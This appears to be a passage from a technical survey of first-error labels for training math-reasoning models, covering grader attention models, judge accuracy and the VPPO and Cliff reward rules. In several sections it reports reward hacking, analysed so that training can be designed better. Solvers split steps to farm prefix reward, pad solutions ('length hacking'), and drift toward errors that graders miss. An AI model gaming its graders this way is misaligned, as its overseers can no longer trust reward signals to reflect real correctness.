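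Applying this bound to a language model requires a short description of each prefix that contains everything relevant to the next step. Two clean prefixes with the same description must have the same chance of a flaw after each kind of step, and the same chances of leading to each later state. "Equation written, not yet solved" does not meet this requirement if one equation is linear and the other quartic. Adding the type of equation would help, but every such detail increases the number of states, and with enough details each prefix becomes its own state again.

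## Graders who skip steps, tire or misjudge

The results so far assume a grader who reads every step up to the first flaw and always recognizes it. Real graders skim, get tired and make mistakes. Researchers in search and advertising have modeled readers who skip items or lose interest, and have proved regret bounds for some of these models. None of the models covers wrong verdicts, which need their own calculation.

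### What silence means in the position-based model

Under the position-based model, the grader examines step k with a fixed probability κ_k, whatever stood before it, and flags the step if it turns out to be flawed. I.e., if θ is the step's flaw rate,

flag rate = κ_k × θ.

If a grader examines step 18 in half of all solutions and the step is flawed in 10%, the grader will flag it in 5%, the product of the two rates. *Optimizing Ranking Systems Online as Bandits* (Li, 2021) describes the cascade model in the same product form, except that the chance of examining an item depends on the items above it.

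This changes the meaning of silence. In an error-free cascade, every step before the flag is sound. In the position-based model, the grader may simply not have looked. By Bayes' rule, an unflagged step is flawed with probability

θ(1 − κ)/(1 − κθ).

If 10% of steps are flawed, the probability that a step the grader did not flag is flawed is zero for a grader who examines every step, 2.2% for one who examines 80% of steps, and 5.3% for one who examines half.

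A grader can also skip steps and still stop at the first flaw noticed. A flag at step 12 then doesn't guarantee that the first 11 steps are sound. At an examination chance of 80% and a flaw rate of 10%, there is a 21% chance that the grader missed at least one flaw among them. If steps fail independently, the hazard estimate from first-error labels (flags at step k divided by solutions that reach it) now estimates κ_k × θ, the examination chance times the flaw rate, instead of θ alone.

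The model also assumes that whether the grader looks at a step does not depend on whether the step is flawed. This fits a grader who skims at random, but not one who slows down when a line looks odd.

### Learning when the examination chances are known

Lagrée, Vernade and Cappé (2016), in *Multiple-Play Bandits in the Position-Based Model*, study how a website can place ads in several slots to get the most clicks. They assume the chance that a visitor examines each slot is already known from past data, because page layouts change less often than ads.

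They estimate an ad's appeal by dividing its clicks by the sum of the examination chances of the slots where it appeared. The same formula works for flags. Suppose a kind of step appears 100 times at a position with an examination chance of 0.9 and 100 times at one with a chance of 0.3, and the grader flags it 12 times in total. The estimated flaw rate is 12/(90 + 30), or 10%.

The alternative of dividing each flag by the chance that its position is examined, then averaging the results, gives too much weight to a single flag at a rarely examined position. If the second position had a 0.03 chance of being examined and the true flaw rate were 10%, this method's standard error would be about 9 percentage points, compared with 3 for the pooled estimate.

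If the examination chances are known, the learner loses little precision by not seeing which steps the grader examined. With a flaw rate of 10% and an examination chance of 0.5, the variance of the pooled estimate is only about 6% higher than it would be if the learner could see this. The loss is small because most of the information comes from flags when flaws are rare, and in this model a flag always means that the grader examined the step and found it flawed.

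Lagrée and colleagues also prove a lower bound on regret, which reflects a trade-off. The site learns about a weak ad faster in the top slot, where more users examine it, but the ad then displaces a better one from the best position. In their simulated example, users who examine the five ads click on them with probabilities of 45%, 35%, 25%, 15% and 5%, and the three slots have examination chances of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Testing the fourth ad in the top slot instead of the bottom one yields about 3.5 times as much information per display but loses six times as many clicks. The bottom slot is therefore the better place to test it, with an unavoidable regret of about 4.0 × log n over n displays. If the bottom slot's examination chance fell towards zero, the multiplier would rise from 4.0 to at most 4.3, because an ad that few people examine also loses few clicks.

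The first algorithm, PBM-UCB, adds an exploration bonus to the pooled estimate. Its regret is logarithmic, but the guarantee weakens quickly as inattention increases. A constant in the bound is about 43 in the simulated example and would be about 340 if the last slot's chance of being examined were 0.1. A second algorithm, PBM-PIE, tests doubtful ads only in the last slot, and its guarantee matches the lower bound whenever that slot is the best place to test them.

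The same cancellation does not occur for a solver. A flaw in a step that the grader rarely examines does as much harm as any other, so the learner gets fewer flags but its loss is no smaller. Counting flags as the loss would restore the cancellation, but it would reward the solver for putting its riskiest steps where the grader is least likely to look.

### When nobody knows where the grader looks

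If the examination chances are unknown, a low flag rate could mean either that the step is rarely flawed or that graders rarely examine it. Komiyama, Honda and Takeda (2017), in *Position-based Multiple-play Bandit Problem with Unknown Position Bias*, describe the same problem in advertising, where a low click rate could be due to the ad or to the slot. They address it by trying several pairings of ads and slots.

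Suppose one ad gets clicks on 10% of displays in the top slot and 5% in the bottom slot, while another gets 4% and 2%. If an ad's click rate is its appeal multiplied by the attention its slot gets, then the bottom slot gets half as much attention as the top one, and the first ad is 2.5 times as appealing as the second. Lagrée and colleagues checked this assumption with logs from the search engine soso.com, using eight queries with 5 to 11 ads each, and found that the click rates were close to such a product.

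Komiyama and colleagues prove a lower bound on regret for this setting and give an algorithm that matches it for large n, under a technical condition. The regret is still logarithmic, so a website can learn the best arrangement without knowing the examination chances, though they assume it knows which slots get more attention.

In a simulation with five ads and two slots, their main algorithm's regret levelled off. Three competing algorithms had regret at least 100 times the lower bound after ten million rounds. One ignored position, one assumed a form of cascade, and the third was PBM-PIE with estimated examination chances. Gauthier, Gaudel and Fromont (2020), in *Position-Based Multiple-Play Bandits with Thompson Sampling*, later proposed another method that does not need the examination chances as input.

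*UniRank* (2022) lists three ranking algorithms that work under both the position-based and cascade click models: BatchRank, TopRank and BubbleRank. As Li describes it, BubbleRank randomly swaps neighboring items and counts only the rounds in which the user clicks exactly one of the two. Since each item spends about half its time in the higher position, the advantage of that position cancels out. The more attractive item eventually collects more of these clicks, and the algorithm then fixes the order.

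All of these methods rely on moving items, but a solver can rarely reorder steps. Even when the same kind of step appears both early and late, the late one may involve longer expressions or depend on more earlier results, so its flaw rate may also differ. If graders flag 10% of algebra steps at step 2 and 5% at step 18, the late steps could have a 5% flaw rate and get the graders' full attention, or have a 10% flaw rate and get half of it, and more labels of the same kind cannot distinguish these two cases.

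Moving steps would not be enough in any case. Komiyama and colleagues point out that their model is redundant, because doubling every ad's appeal and halving every examination chance leaves all the click rates unchanged. They set the top slot's examination chance to 1. A website loses nothing by this, because it cares about click rates, which are the product of appeal and examination chance. The same convention could hide half of a solver's errors, since the grader may miss flaws even at step 1.

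### Planting errors to measure attention

One way to separate attention from flaw rates is to insert known errors at random positions in otherwise sound solutions and count how many the grader flags. This proposal follows from the model's algebra, and the numbers below are hypothetical.

Suppose graders reach 200 planted errors at step 18 and flag 100 of them. The estimated catch rate is 50%, so an ordinary flag rate of 5% implies a flaw rate of 0.05/0.5 = 10%. The 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is about 43% to 57%, which puts the flaw rate between 8.8% and 11.6%, ignoring uncertainty in the flag rate.

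Planted errors have to be placed at random so that their difficulty does not vary with position. If the easy errors all went into early steps, graders' attention would appear to decline even if it did not. The steps before the planted error also need to be sound, since otherwise the grader might stop at a natural flaw first.

The most doubtful requirement is that planted errors be as hard to notice as natural ones. A changed sign is easy to plant and often easy to spot, while a natural error may be a plausible theorem applied where one of its conditions fails. If graders catch 90% of planted errors but only half of natural ones, the corrected flaw rate is 5.6% when the true rate is 10%. Reusing errors that solvers made would help, but only errors that someone has noticed can be collected. Graders who know about the test may also read more carefully than usual.

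Planted errors show how often a grader misses a flaw, but not whether the grader skipped the step or read it and misjudged it. The overall catch rate is enough to correct estimates of flaw rates. The reason for a miss matters when trying to improve the grading, because shorter sessions might reduce skipping but not misjudgment.

### Graders who carry on or give up

The *dependent click model* allows for readers who continue after a click. The reader goes down the list and clicks on every attractive page. After each click, the reader leaves satisfied with a probability that depends on the page's position, and otherwise reads on. If that probability is always 1, the model is the ordinary cascade. *DCM Bandits* (Katariya, Kveton and colleagues, 2016) turns the dependent click model into a bandit problem.

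The corresponding grader sometimes keeps reading after flagging a flaw. Every step up to the last flag then has a verdict, but the absence of later flags is ambiguous. In an example from Katariya and colleagues, a user clicks the second and third of four pages. The user may then have left satisfied, or may have looked at the fourth page and found it unattractive.

Suppose a grader continues after half of all flags, and each later step has a 10% chance of being flawed. If ten steps follow a flag and none of them is flagged, there is a 74% chance that the grader stopped reading. Asking graders to record where they stopped would remove this ambiguity with almost no extra effort.

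Katariya and colleagues' algorithm learns only from the pages up to the last click, or from the whole list if there was no click. It gets at least as many verdicts as a cascade learner, so they could reuse the earlier proof for CascadeKL-UCB. If the probability of leaving after a click is γ at every position, the regret bound is the cascade bound multiplied by γ/(1 − p)^(K−1), where p is the attraction probability of the best page and K is the length of the list. For four pages and p = 0.2, the multiplier is about 2γ. If the probability of leaving varies by position, the algorithm also needs to be given which positions have the higher probabilities, but not their values. Like the other bounds for search, these do not apply directly to a solver.

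A tired grader may also give up without finding a flaw. The *dynamic Bayesian network model* of search allows for this with a persistence parameter, the probability that an unsatisfied user goes on to the next page. Each page also has its own probability of satisfying a user who clicks on it.

Graders who give up early make the "no error" label less reliable. Suppose each step of a 20-step solution has a 10% chance of being flawed, and the grader recognizes every flaw but has a 2% chance of quitting after each sound step. Quitting raises the share of "no error" labels from 12% to 22%, and only 55% of those labels are correct. In the other solutions, the first flaw comes after the grader stopped reading. A rule that treats every "no error" label as a verdict on all 20 steps would record those late flaws as successes.

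*Cascading Bandits* tests a cascade learner, CascadeKL-UCB, on simulated users of this kind. The simulations used the dynamic Bayesian network model with 16 pages and lists of four, setting persistence to 1 or 0.7 and the probability of satisfaction after a click to 1 or 0.7. CascadeKL-UCB treated the last click as a sign of satisfaction, which it often was not. Over 100,000 rounds, its regret flattened in every setting. An alternative that ran a separate bandit algorithm for each position had about three times as much regret.

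No theorem supports this result. The paper's explanation is that the learner does not need exact values to perform well, and the test's design supports this. Every page had the same probability of satisfying a user who clicked, so the learner's mistake affected all pages in much the same way and could leave their order intact. A simulation by Komiyama and colleagues shows the limits of this robustness, since the algorithm for the dependent click model was among the three that did badly on position-based data.

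### Wrong verdicts

A grader who reads every step can still pass a flawed one or flag a sound one. Suppose each step is flawed 10% of the time, and the grader catches 80% of the flaws and raises a false alarm on 5% of sound steps, independently at each step. The chance of a flag at each step the grader reaches is

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.125.

The grader flags each step it reads with probability 0.125, so it reaches step 20 in only 0.875^19, or 7.9%, of solutions. False alarms account for 0.045 of that 0.125, so 36% of flags are on sound steps.

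| 20-step solutions, 10% flaws per step | Perfect grader | 80% caught, 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Grader reaches step 20 | 13.5% | 7.9% |
| Label is "no error" | 12.2% | 6.9% |
| "No error" labels that are correct | 100% | 63% |
| Flags on a flawed step | 100% | 64% |
| Flags on the first flawed step | 100% | 57% |

The last two rows differ because the grader sometimes misses the first flaw and flags a later one. Small error rates also add up over a long solution. A grader who wrongly flags 5% of sound steps will flag a step in 64% of such solutions even when they are fully sound.

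If the catch rate c and the false-alarm rate f are known, the learner can recover the flaw rate from the flag rate m:

θ = (m − f)/(c − f).

Here this gives (0.125 − 0.05)/0.75 = 10%. Planted errors give an estimate of c, and flags on solutions already known to be sound give an estimate of f. Planting takes more solutions when graders raise false alarms, because a false alarm stops the grader before the planted error. A grader reaches an error planted at step 18 of an otherwise sound solution only 42% of the time, so 200 verdicts on that step take about 480 solutions.

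Suppose the learner makes no correction. If c and f are the same for every kind of step, and c is larger than f, the kinds with fewer flaws still get fewer flags, so two plans that differ in a single step keep their order. Plans of different lengths may not, because each extra step adds a chance of a false alarm. Ten steps with a 1% flaw rate are all sound 90% of the time, compared with 86% for five steps with a 3% flaw rate. With this grader, the longer plan gets a "no error" label 55% of the time and the shorter one 69%. A learner that relies on the labels will choose the shorter plan and solve fewer problems.

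### Settling on errors that the grader misses

The more serious problem arises when some kinds of error are harder to notice than others. Suppose a solver can write five-step solutions in either of two styles. Style A has a flaw in 10% of its steps, and the grader catches 90% of those flaws. Style B has a flaw in 20% of its steps, but the grader catches only 20% of them, perhaps because each line skips several calculations. The grader never flags a correct step.

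| | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw rate per step | 10% | 20% |
| Share of flaws caught | 90% | 20% |
| Flag rate per step | 9% | 4% |
| Solutions with no flag | 62% | 82% |
| Solutions that are fully sound | 59% | 33% |

Style B gets fewer flags, so the learner chooses it. Each choice of B yields 0.59 − 0.33 = 0.26 fewer fully sound solutions on average. That is about 263 over 1,000 problems and 263,000 over a million, so the regret grows linearly.

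CombCascade's regret bound still holds here, because the labels behave exactly like those of a cascade in which steps succeed 91% of the time in style A and 96% in style B. The bound guarantees that the learner will get close to the highest possible number of "no error" labels. The learner does this by choosing B, which is the wrong choice, and a more efficient algorithm would choose B sooner.

More exploration would not help either, because style B would still get fewer flags even if the learner tried both styles equally often forever. The learner needs the grader's catch rate for each style. Dividing 9% by 0.9 and 4% by 0.2 gives the true flaw rates of 10% and 20%, but a catch rate averaged over the two styles would leave their order wrong. Planted errors would therefore have to cover each style separately. The learner's choice changes once the grader catches more than 45% of the flaws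 in style B, so even a modest improvement on the errors that are hardest to see could help more than many additional labels.

This loss is harder to detect than the one caused by unjudged late steps, because the labels show how many steps went unjudged but not how many verdicts are wrong.

### How close model judges come to the first error

In *CLIFF*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) train language models with a method that gives different credit to the text before and after the first mistake. Before using other language models as judges in this training, they measured how well those judges locate first errors. They selected 100 model-written solutions to problems from a mathematics training set, 50 correct and 50 incorrect. Human experts marked the first wrong step in each incorrect solution, following the same instructions as the model judges.

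The three judges were the open-weight models Qwen3-32B and Gemma3-27B and a stronger model that the paper calls only "SOTA" (state of the art). Each judge worked with a reference solution, which was its own attempt at the problem, a correct solution or a deliberately incorrect one. Han and colleagues counted the sentences between the first error the judge identified and the first error the experts identified.

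| Judge | Reference solution | Agreement with answer checker | Average distance in sentences | Within one sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Its own | 88% | 3.00 | 68% |
| Gemma3-27B | Its own | 86% | 4.52 | 39% |
| Stronger model | Its own | 91% | 1.23 | 82% |
| Qwen3-32B | Correct | 91% | 3.30 | 57% |
| Gemma3-27B | Correct | 93% | 3.77 | 52% |
| Stronger model | Correct | 92% | 1.21 | 80% |
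| Qwen3-32B | Incorrect | 60% | 4.70 | 42% |
| Gemma3-27B | Incorrect | 51% | 5.56 | 44% |
| Stronger model | Incorrect | 81% | 2.05 | 73% |

The third column covers only judgments of whether the whole solution is right or wrong. All three judges did well at this when given a correct reference, but locating the error was harder. Gemma3-27B agreed with the checker on 93% of solutions but placed the first error within one sentence of the experts' choice only 52% of the time. A model's high accuracy on whole solutions is therefore weak evidence that its first-error labels are accurate.

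Some misses were also much larger than the averages. With a correct reference, Qwen3-32B was within one sentence in 57% of cases, yet its average distance was 3.3 sentences. In the other 43%, it must have been off by six to eight sentences on average, which is too far to be explained by disagreement about where a step begins.

Han and colleagues conclude that a correct reference makes localization more accurate. This holds for Gemma3-27B, but Qwen3-32B did slightly worse with the correct reference than with its own, and the stronger model hardly changed. With only 50 incorrect solutions, a share of around 60% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so small differences in the table may be noise.

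An incorrect reference does much clearer damage. Gemma3-27B's agreement with the checker fell to 51%, about what guessing would achieve on a balanced set. Such errors are unlikely to be independent, because a judge that uses one bad reference for every solution to a problem may misjudge them all in the same way. Averaging over more solutions to that problem would not remove the bias.

It is less clear which way the judges erred on whole solutions. Han and colleagues write that judges rarely reject correct solutions and that most disagreements are "false negatives". But they explain some of these by saying that the automatic checker may accept a right answer reached through flawed reasoning. In those cases, the judge would have rejected a solution that the checker accepted. Their later observations during training also suggest this kind of disagreement. If so, some apparent false alarms may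 be real flaws that the answer checker could not detect.

The distances are similarly limited because they do not distinguish early flags from late ones, which lead to at least one flawed step being counted as sound. Correcting a learner's estimates would require the catch rate and the false-alarm rate at each position and for each kind of error, neither of which can be found from an average distance in sentences.

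## What the unjudged steps contain and how training treats them

In a wrong solution, most of the steps usually come after the clean prefix. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu and colleagues measured this on 3,000 wrong solutions that a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, wrote during training. The clean prefix averaged 34% of the steps, and 88% of the solutions had at least one sound step before the first error.

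The other 66% is the first flawed step plus the suffix. A ten-step solution would then have 3.4 clean steps, one flawed step and 5.6 steps that a first-error label leaves unjudged. The hypothetical 20-step solver with a 0.1 chance of a flaw per step gives similar figures. Among its flawed solutions, 89% begin with a sound step, and the clean prefix averages 31%. This match does not show that real steps fail independently at a constant rate, since many other patterns would produce the same two figures.

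Liu and colleagues located these errors automatically, using Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the PRM from *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). They counted the first step that scored below 0.8 as the first error and ignored the PRM's scores for later steps. They also compared the PRM with OpenAI's o1, which was given the correct final answer, on a random sample of 300 responses. The PRM picked the same step as o1 in 60.3% of cases, an earlier one in 25.0%, a later one in 9.3% and none in 3.3%.

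Since early flags outnumber late ones, Liu and colleagues think the true clean prefix is probably longer than 34%. Their inference assumes that o1 is the better judge, which seems likely. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) lists ProcessBench scores of 73.5 for the PRM and 87.9 for o1-mini, a smaller relative of o1.

Han and colleagues tracked a similar share while training a different model, Phi-4-mini, with their method Cliff. The clean prefix of its wrong solutions grew to about half the text within roughly 50 training steps, then levelled off. This figure is not directly comparable with the 34% because they measured text in tokens (word fragments) and used other language models as judges. By either measure, about half or more of a typical wrong solution goes unjudged.

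### Restarting from the clean prefix

Liu and colleagues also tested whether clean prefixes are worth keeping. They had a partly trained Qwen3-4B-Base write 32 solutions to each of the 30 problems in the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). They then kept the clean prefix of every wrong solution and had the model continue it 32 times. On eight problems, all 32 original solutions failed but at least one continuation reached the right answer. On one problem, at least one original solution was right but every continuation failed.

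They conclude that failure on hard problems often comes from a valid line of reasoning going off course rather than from missing knowledge. However, the two sides of the comparison had very different numbers of attempts, since a problem with 32 wrong solutions can get up to 32 × 32 = 1,024 continuations. Suppose a solver has a 0.2% chance of success per attempt and the prefixes don't help. It has a 94% chance of failing 32 times in a row, but an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so even 1,024 blind guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time.

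The fair comparison would be with 1,024 fresh solutions per problem. Without it, the study shows that some clean prefixes can lead to a right answer, but not that they make a right answer more likely. The study also replaces the original suffixes, so it doesn't show how many of their steps were sound.

### Late verdicts come mostly from easy problems

The late steps that graders judge are unrepresentative of late steps in general. In a hypothetical set of problems, half are easy, with a 2% chance of a flaw at each step, and half are hard, with a 20% chance. Within each group, flaws occur independently and at a constant rate.

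The grader judges step 1 of every solution and finds a flaw in 11% of them. It judges step 10 only if the first nine steps are sound, which is true of 83% of solutions to easy problems (0.98⁹) but only 13% of solutions to hard ones (0.8⁹). Easy problems therefore account for 86% of the verdicts on step 10, and the apparent flaw rate falls to 4.5% (0.86 × 2% + 0.14 × 20%).

| Step | Share of verdicts from easy problems | Flaw rate among judged steps |
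|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 11% |
| 5 | 69% | 7.5% |
| 10 | 86% | 4.5% |
| 20 | 98% | 2.4% |

The solver seems to make errors less often at later steps, although neither group changed. If steps keep their usual flaw rate after an error, 17% of the unjudged steps at position 10 are flawed, nearly four times the rate among the judged steps.

The hazards in the last column are correct for the solutions that reach each step, but a learner goes wrong if it treats them as properties of the steps. Suppose one kind of step, used first, is flawed in 1.5% of easy problems and 15% of hard ones, while another, used tenth, is flawed in 2% and 20%. The second kind is worse on both groups, but its flaw rate in the labels is about 4.6%, compared with 8.3% for the first. A learner that pools verdicts, as CombCascade does, will therefore choose the second kind over the first.

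Separate estimates for easy and hard problems would remove this bias, and a PRM can make them to some extent because it reads the problem. But it would still have very little data on late steps in hard problems. In this example, only 1.4% of solutions to hard problems reach step 20, so collecting 1,000 verdicts at that step takes about 69,000 solutions.

### Can a step after an error be correct?

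Some researchers see little to gain from judging the suffix. Duan and colleagues find the correctness of later steps too difficult to define. Han and colleagues compare the situation to vacuous implication in logic, where "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, whatever B is. Reasoning that builds on a false line would then be neither right nor wrong in any useful sense. They present this as motivation, not proof, and it applies only to steps that use the false line.

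Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, object that reasoning models often notice their own mistakes. Since o1, such models have written long solutions in which they check results, abandon approaches and start again. Sound steps can therefore follow flawed ones. The rectangle solution from the start, which wrongly concludes that w = 6, could continue like this:

6. Check: the perimeter would be 2(6 + 12) = 36, not 30. Since 6w = 30, w must be 5.
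7. The length is 10 and the area is 50.

Yang and colleagues have two rules for steps after an error. Under *Error Propagation*, a step is flawed if it builds on an earlier mistake without correcting it or starting a new approach. Under *Error Cessation*, a step is sound if it corrects the mistake or starts a new approach that is free of errors. By these rules, steps 4 and 5 are flawed, and steps 6 and 7 are sound.

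Other labeling schemes produce different labels because they define correctness differently. *AutoPRM* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) splits a problem into subquestions and compares each intermediate answer with its own reference value. Monte Carlo labeling has a model write several continuations from a step and counts how many reach the right final answer. In its usual yes-or-no form, the step passes if at least one does.

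| Test for a sound step | Step 3 (w = 6) | Steps 4 and 5 | Steps 6 and 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows from the lines above | flawed | sound | sound |
| Matches a reference value | flawed | flawed | sound |
| Can still lead to the right answer | sound, if the solver often checks its work | sound, likewise | sound |
| Error Propagation and Cessation | flawed | flawed | sound |
| First-error label | flawed | – | – |

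The third test does worst on solutions of this kind. A solver that is good at catching mistakes makes its mistakes look harmless, so the verdict on step 3 depends on which solver continues the solution. When Yang and colleagues had two models label the same 1,000 solutions this way, the models agreed on only 79% of the steps, and on a smaller share in longer solutions.

Defining correctness after an error is therefore possible, but the definition has to suit the purpose. Someone who wants to know whether a solver recovers needs a verdict that changes at step 6. If any false statement makes a proof unacceptable, the grader can reject it at step 3.

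### What labels on later steps add

Yang and colleagues used o1 to label long solutions under their two rules. Annotators with university degrees then reviewed its labels on a test set, accepting a label only if both the verdict and the stated reason seemed right. They accepted 96.3% of o1's labels, compared with 72.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 66.8% for GPT-4o. The rules are evidently clear enough for a strong model to apply. But the annotators saw each verdict before judging it, so they would probably have reached the same verdict less than 96.3% of the time on their own.

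Existing PRMs had trouble with solutions in which the solver makes a mistake and later corrects it. Yang and colleagues collected two sets of solutions with correct final answers, one with no flawed steps and one with corrected mistakes. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 98% of the first set and 88% of the second. The acceptance rate fell from 93% to 59% for Skywork-PRM-7B and from 79% to 27% for MathShepherd-PRM-7B. Yang and colleagues count every rejection as an error, although rejecting a solution that contains a flaw is reasonable for a model trained to find the first one.

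They trained their own PRM on 1.7 million labeled samples and compared it with five others. In the main test, a solver wrote 64 solutions to each problem, and the PRM chose the one with the highest score at its final step. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, the chosen solution was correct for 81.6% of problems, versus 77.8% with the best alternative PRM. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, their PRM and the best alternative each chose eight correct solutions.

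Its average lead over the other PRMs grew with the length of the solutions, from 0.4 percentage points on grade-school problems with about seven steps each to 8.0 points on AIME 2024 with about 26. The frequency of words such as "rethink" and "reconsider" also rose, from 2.5 to 12 per solution. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that their labels help most when solvers revise their work. It could equally reflect training data with longer solutions or harder problems. The 8-point lead on AIME 2024 is also equivalent to between two and three problems.

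A more direct test isolates the suffix labels. Yang and colleagues trained one PRM on all their labels, one on the same solutions with every label after the first error removed, and one on truncated labels from enough additional solutions to match the original number of labels. They again had each PRM choose among 8 to 64 solutions:

| Training labels | MATH500, best of 8 | MATH500, best of 64 | AIME 2024, best of 8 | AIME 2024, best of 64 |
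|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the first error | 76.4% | 78.0% | 4 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Up to the first error, with more solutions | 77.0% | 79.2% | 4 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| All steps | 78.6% | 79.2% | 5 of 30 | 7 of 30 |

For the same solutions, labels on later steps improved the PRMs' choice of solution. With equal numbers of labels, most of the advantage on MATH500 disappeared. Averaged over choices among 8, 16, 32 and 64 solutions, the PRMs in the last two rows of the table both scored about 78.5%, and the PRM in the first row scored 77.4%. The small lead on AIME 2024 remained, but it amounts to one or two problems.

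On this evidence, a label in the suffix is about as useful as one in a clean prefix. It comes from a solution the team already has, which helps when solutions are long or scarce. But the evidence does not show that first-error labels leave a PRM unable to handle self-correction.

### Three assumptions about missing verdicts

Graders don't judge the steps after the first flawed one, so every way of treating those steps in training requires an assumption about the missing verdicts.

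The simplest treatment is to leave the suffix out. Duan and colleagues end their labels at the first error, so later steps contribute nothing to training. This does not distort the hazards that the PRM learns, but the training data contain no labeled steps after an error, so the PRM's scores for such steps are extrapolations. That doesn't matter when the PRM is used only to find the first error. It could matter in the tests of Yang and colleagues, which rank solutions by the score at the final step. In a flawed solution, that step usually comes after the error. The PRMs trained on truncated labels still did well in these tests, so the extrapolations seem to have been good enough.

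Another option is to mark every step after the first flaw wrong. Yang and colleagues attribute this assumption to earlier PRM work in general, but they also say that the usual methods use only the steps up to the first error, which is a different treatment. Marking these steps wrong sets q_k, the chance of a flaw at step k after an earlier flaw, to 1. In the example with 20 steps and a flaw chance of 0.1, an average of 11.2 steps per solution come after the first flaw. If 10% of those are flawed, about ten of the 11.2 labels are incorrect. If each label instead refers to the whole prefix, as Jia and colleagues define it, all of them are correct.

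The third option is to penalize the suffix as a block, which is common when the model in training is the solver. Every token after the first error gets the same negative signal, whether or not its step is sound. This assumes that discouraging the whole suffix does more good than harm on average, which is plausible when the suffix carries a wrong value through to a wrong answer. It is less plausible when the suffix contains a good correction followed by a second mistake, because the penalty then discourages the correction too. A harmless late step also gets the same penalty as one that deletes a company's files.

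### Reward rules that split a solution at the first error

Two recent methods penalize the suffix as a block but treat the clean prefix more gently. Both build on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a standard way of training solvers on problems with checkable answers. In GRPO, the solver writes a group of solutions to one problem, and each earns a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The *advantage* of a solution is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Every token in a solution has the same advantage, so a wrong answer also penalizes the sound steps before the mistake.

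Liu and colleagues call their method Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO). It gives tokens in a correct solution a value of 1. In a wrong solution, tokens before the first error get α = 0.5 and the rest get 0. The method then subtracts the group's average, without dividing by the standard deviation.

Cliff starts from GRPO's advantages, A_cor for correct solutions and A_inc for wrong ones. Tokens in the clean prefix of a wrong solution get λ × A_cor instead of A_inc. Cliff then subtracts an offset b from every token's advantage so that the average over the group is zero. In the main experiments λ is 0, so each token in the clean prefix gets an advantage of −b.

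Take a group of 12 solutions of equal length. Three are correct, and in each of the other nine the clean prefix is a third of the text. The three rules then give these advantages:

| | Correct solution | Clean prefix of a wrong solution | Rest of a wrong solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| VPPO | 0.63 | 0.13 | −0.38 |
| Cliff, λ = 0 | 1.59 | −0.14 | −0.72 |

The VPPO figures are smaller partly because the method doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The more important difference is the sign in the middle column. In this group, VPPO encourages clean prefixes, while Cliff still discourages them, though much less than GRPO does. Han and colleagues' abstract describes the prefix advantage as positive, but it isn't positive here or at the typical offset of about 0.05 that they report.

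Under VPPO, the sign of the advantage can also change. If most of the group is correct, the average exceeds 0.5 and even clean prefixes get a negative advantage. Liu and colleagues set these negative values to zero when they train a more capable, instruction-tuned solver.

The methods also differ when every solution in the group is wrong. GRPO learns nothing from such a group, because all the rewards are equal. VPPO still favors clean prefixes over what follows them, and according to the sample-size theorem, the gain is largest in this case. Cliff skips these groups, so it misses that gain.

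VPPO looks for a first error only when the final answer is wrong. If the solver corrects itself and gets the right answer, the whole solution gets full credit, including the mistake. Cliff's judge also reads solutions with the right answer and can reject one for an undeniable error, but it is instructed not to flag a failed attempt that the solver later corrects. Its label therefore marks the first mistake the solver did not repair, and the judge has to read past a mistake to find out whether it counts. In the cascade model, by contrast, the verdict on a step never depends on later steps.

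### How rewarding the prefix can backfire

A solver can get more reward for its clean prefix, without reasoning any better, by splitting its work into smaller steps. A large step that contains an error gets no reward, but if the solver splits that step, everything before the error is rewarded. VPPO has the solver number its steps, and when Liu and colleagues rewarded the entire clean prefix, the solver began to split its work this way. In one example, it took 26 steps for a problem that another version solved in four.

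To remedy this, they leave the last tokens of the clean prefix unrewarded, as many as there are in the question. This kept the number of steps down and raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight math benchmarks from 34.4% to 35.4%. They acknowledge that the cutoff is a rule of thumb and that the method still depends on how the solver numbers its steps.

Han and colleagues worry about a similar problem, which they call *length hacking*. If each token in a clean prefix has a positive advantage, the solver can increase its total advantage by adding true but useless text before the hard part. With λ = 1 in the group of 12, tokens in a clean prefix have the same advantage as tokens in a correct solution, so a failed solution with a long clean prefix can receive more total advantage than a short correct one.

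They also derive when each rule pushes solutions to become longer. Let ρ be the average length of the correct solutions divided by that of the wrong ones, s the average share of a wrong solution that is clean, and μ the share of solutions that are correct. GRPO favors longer solutions only if ρ > 1, so length has to go with success. For Cliff, the condition is

ρ > 1 − s × (1 + λ(1 − μ)/μ).

With s = 1/3 and μ = 1/4, the threshold is 2/3 for λ = 0 and −1/3 for λ = 1. Since ρ is never negative, λ = 1 always favors longer solutions in such a group. Setting λ to 0 still favors them until correct solutions are a third shorter than wrong ones. But as long as b is positive, a wrong solution gains nothing by extending its clean prefix.

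The experimental results are mostly consistent with this analysis. With Qwen3-4B as the solver, average accuracy on four math benchmarks was 65.7% for λ = 0, 64.7% for λ = 0.5 and 64.0% for λ = 1, with solutions averaging 1,506, 1,481 and 1,959 tokens respectively. Even λ = 1 was more accurate than GRPO, which scored 61.7% with 1,279 tokens, so rewarding the prefix made solutions longer without improving accuracy but did not cancel the benefit of locating the error.

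Cliff treats every token of a solution that hits the length limit as flawed. A judge may find no mistake in an unfinished argument, and without this rule the whole text would then count as a clean prefix. Some of the steps marked as flawed may be correct, but the rule stops the solver from avoiding a penalty by never reaching a conclusion.

### How much the split improves training

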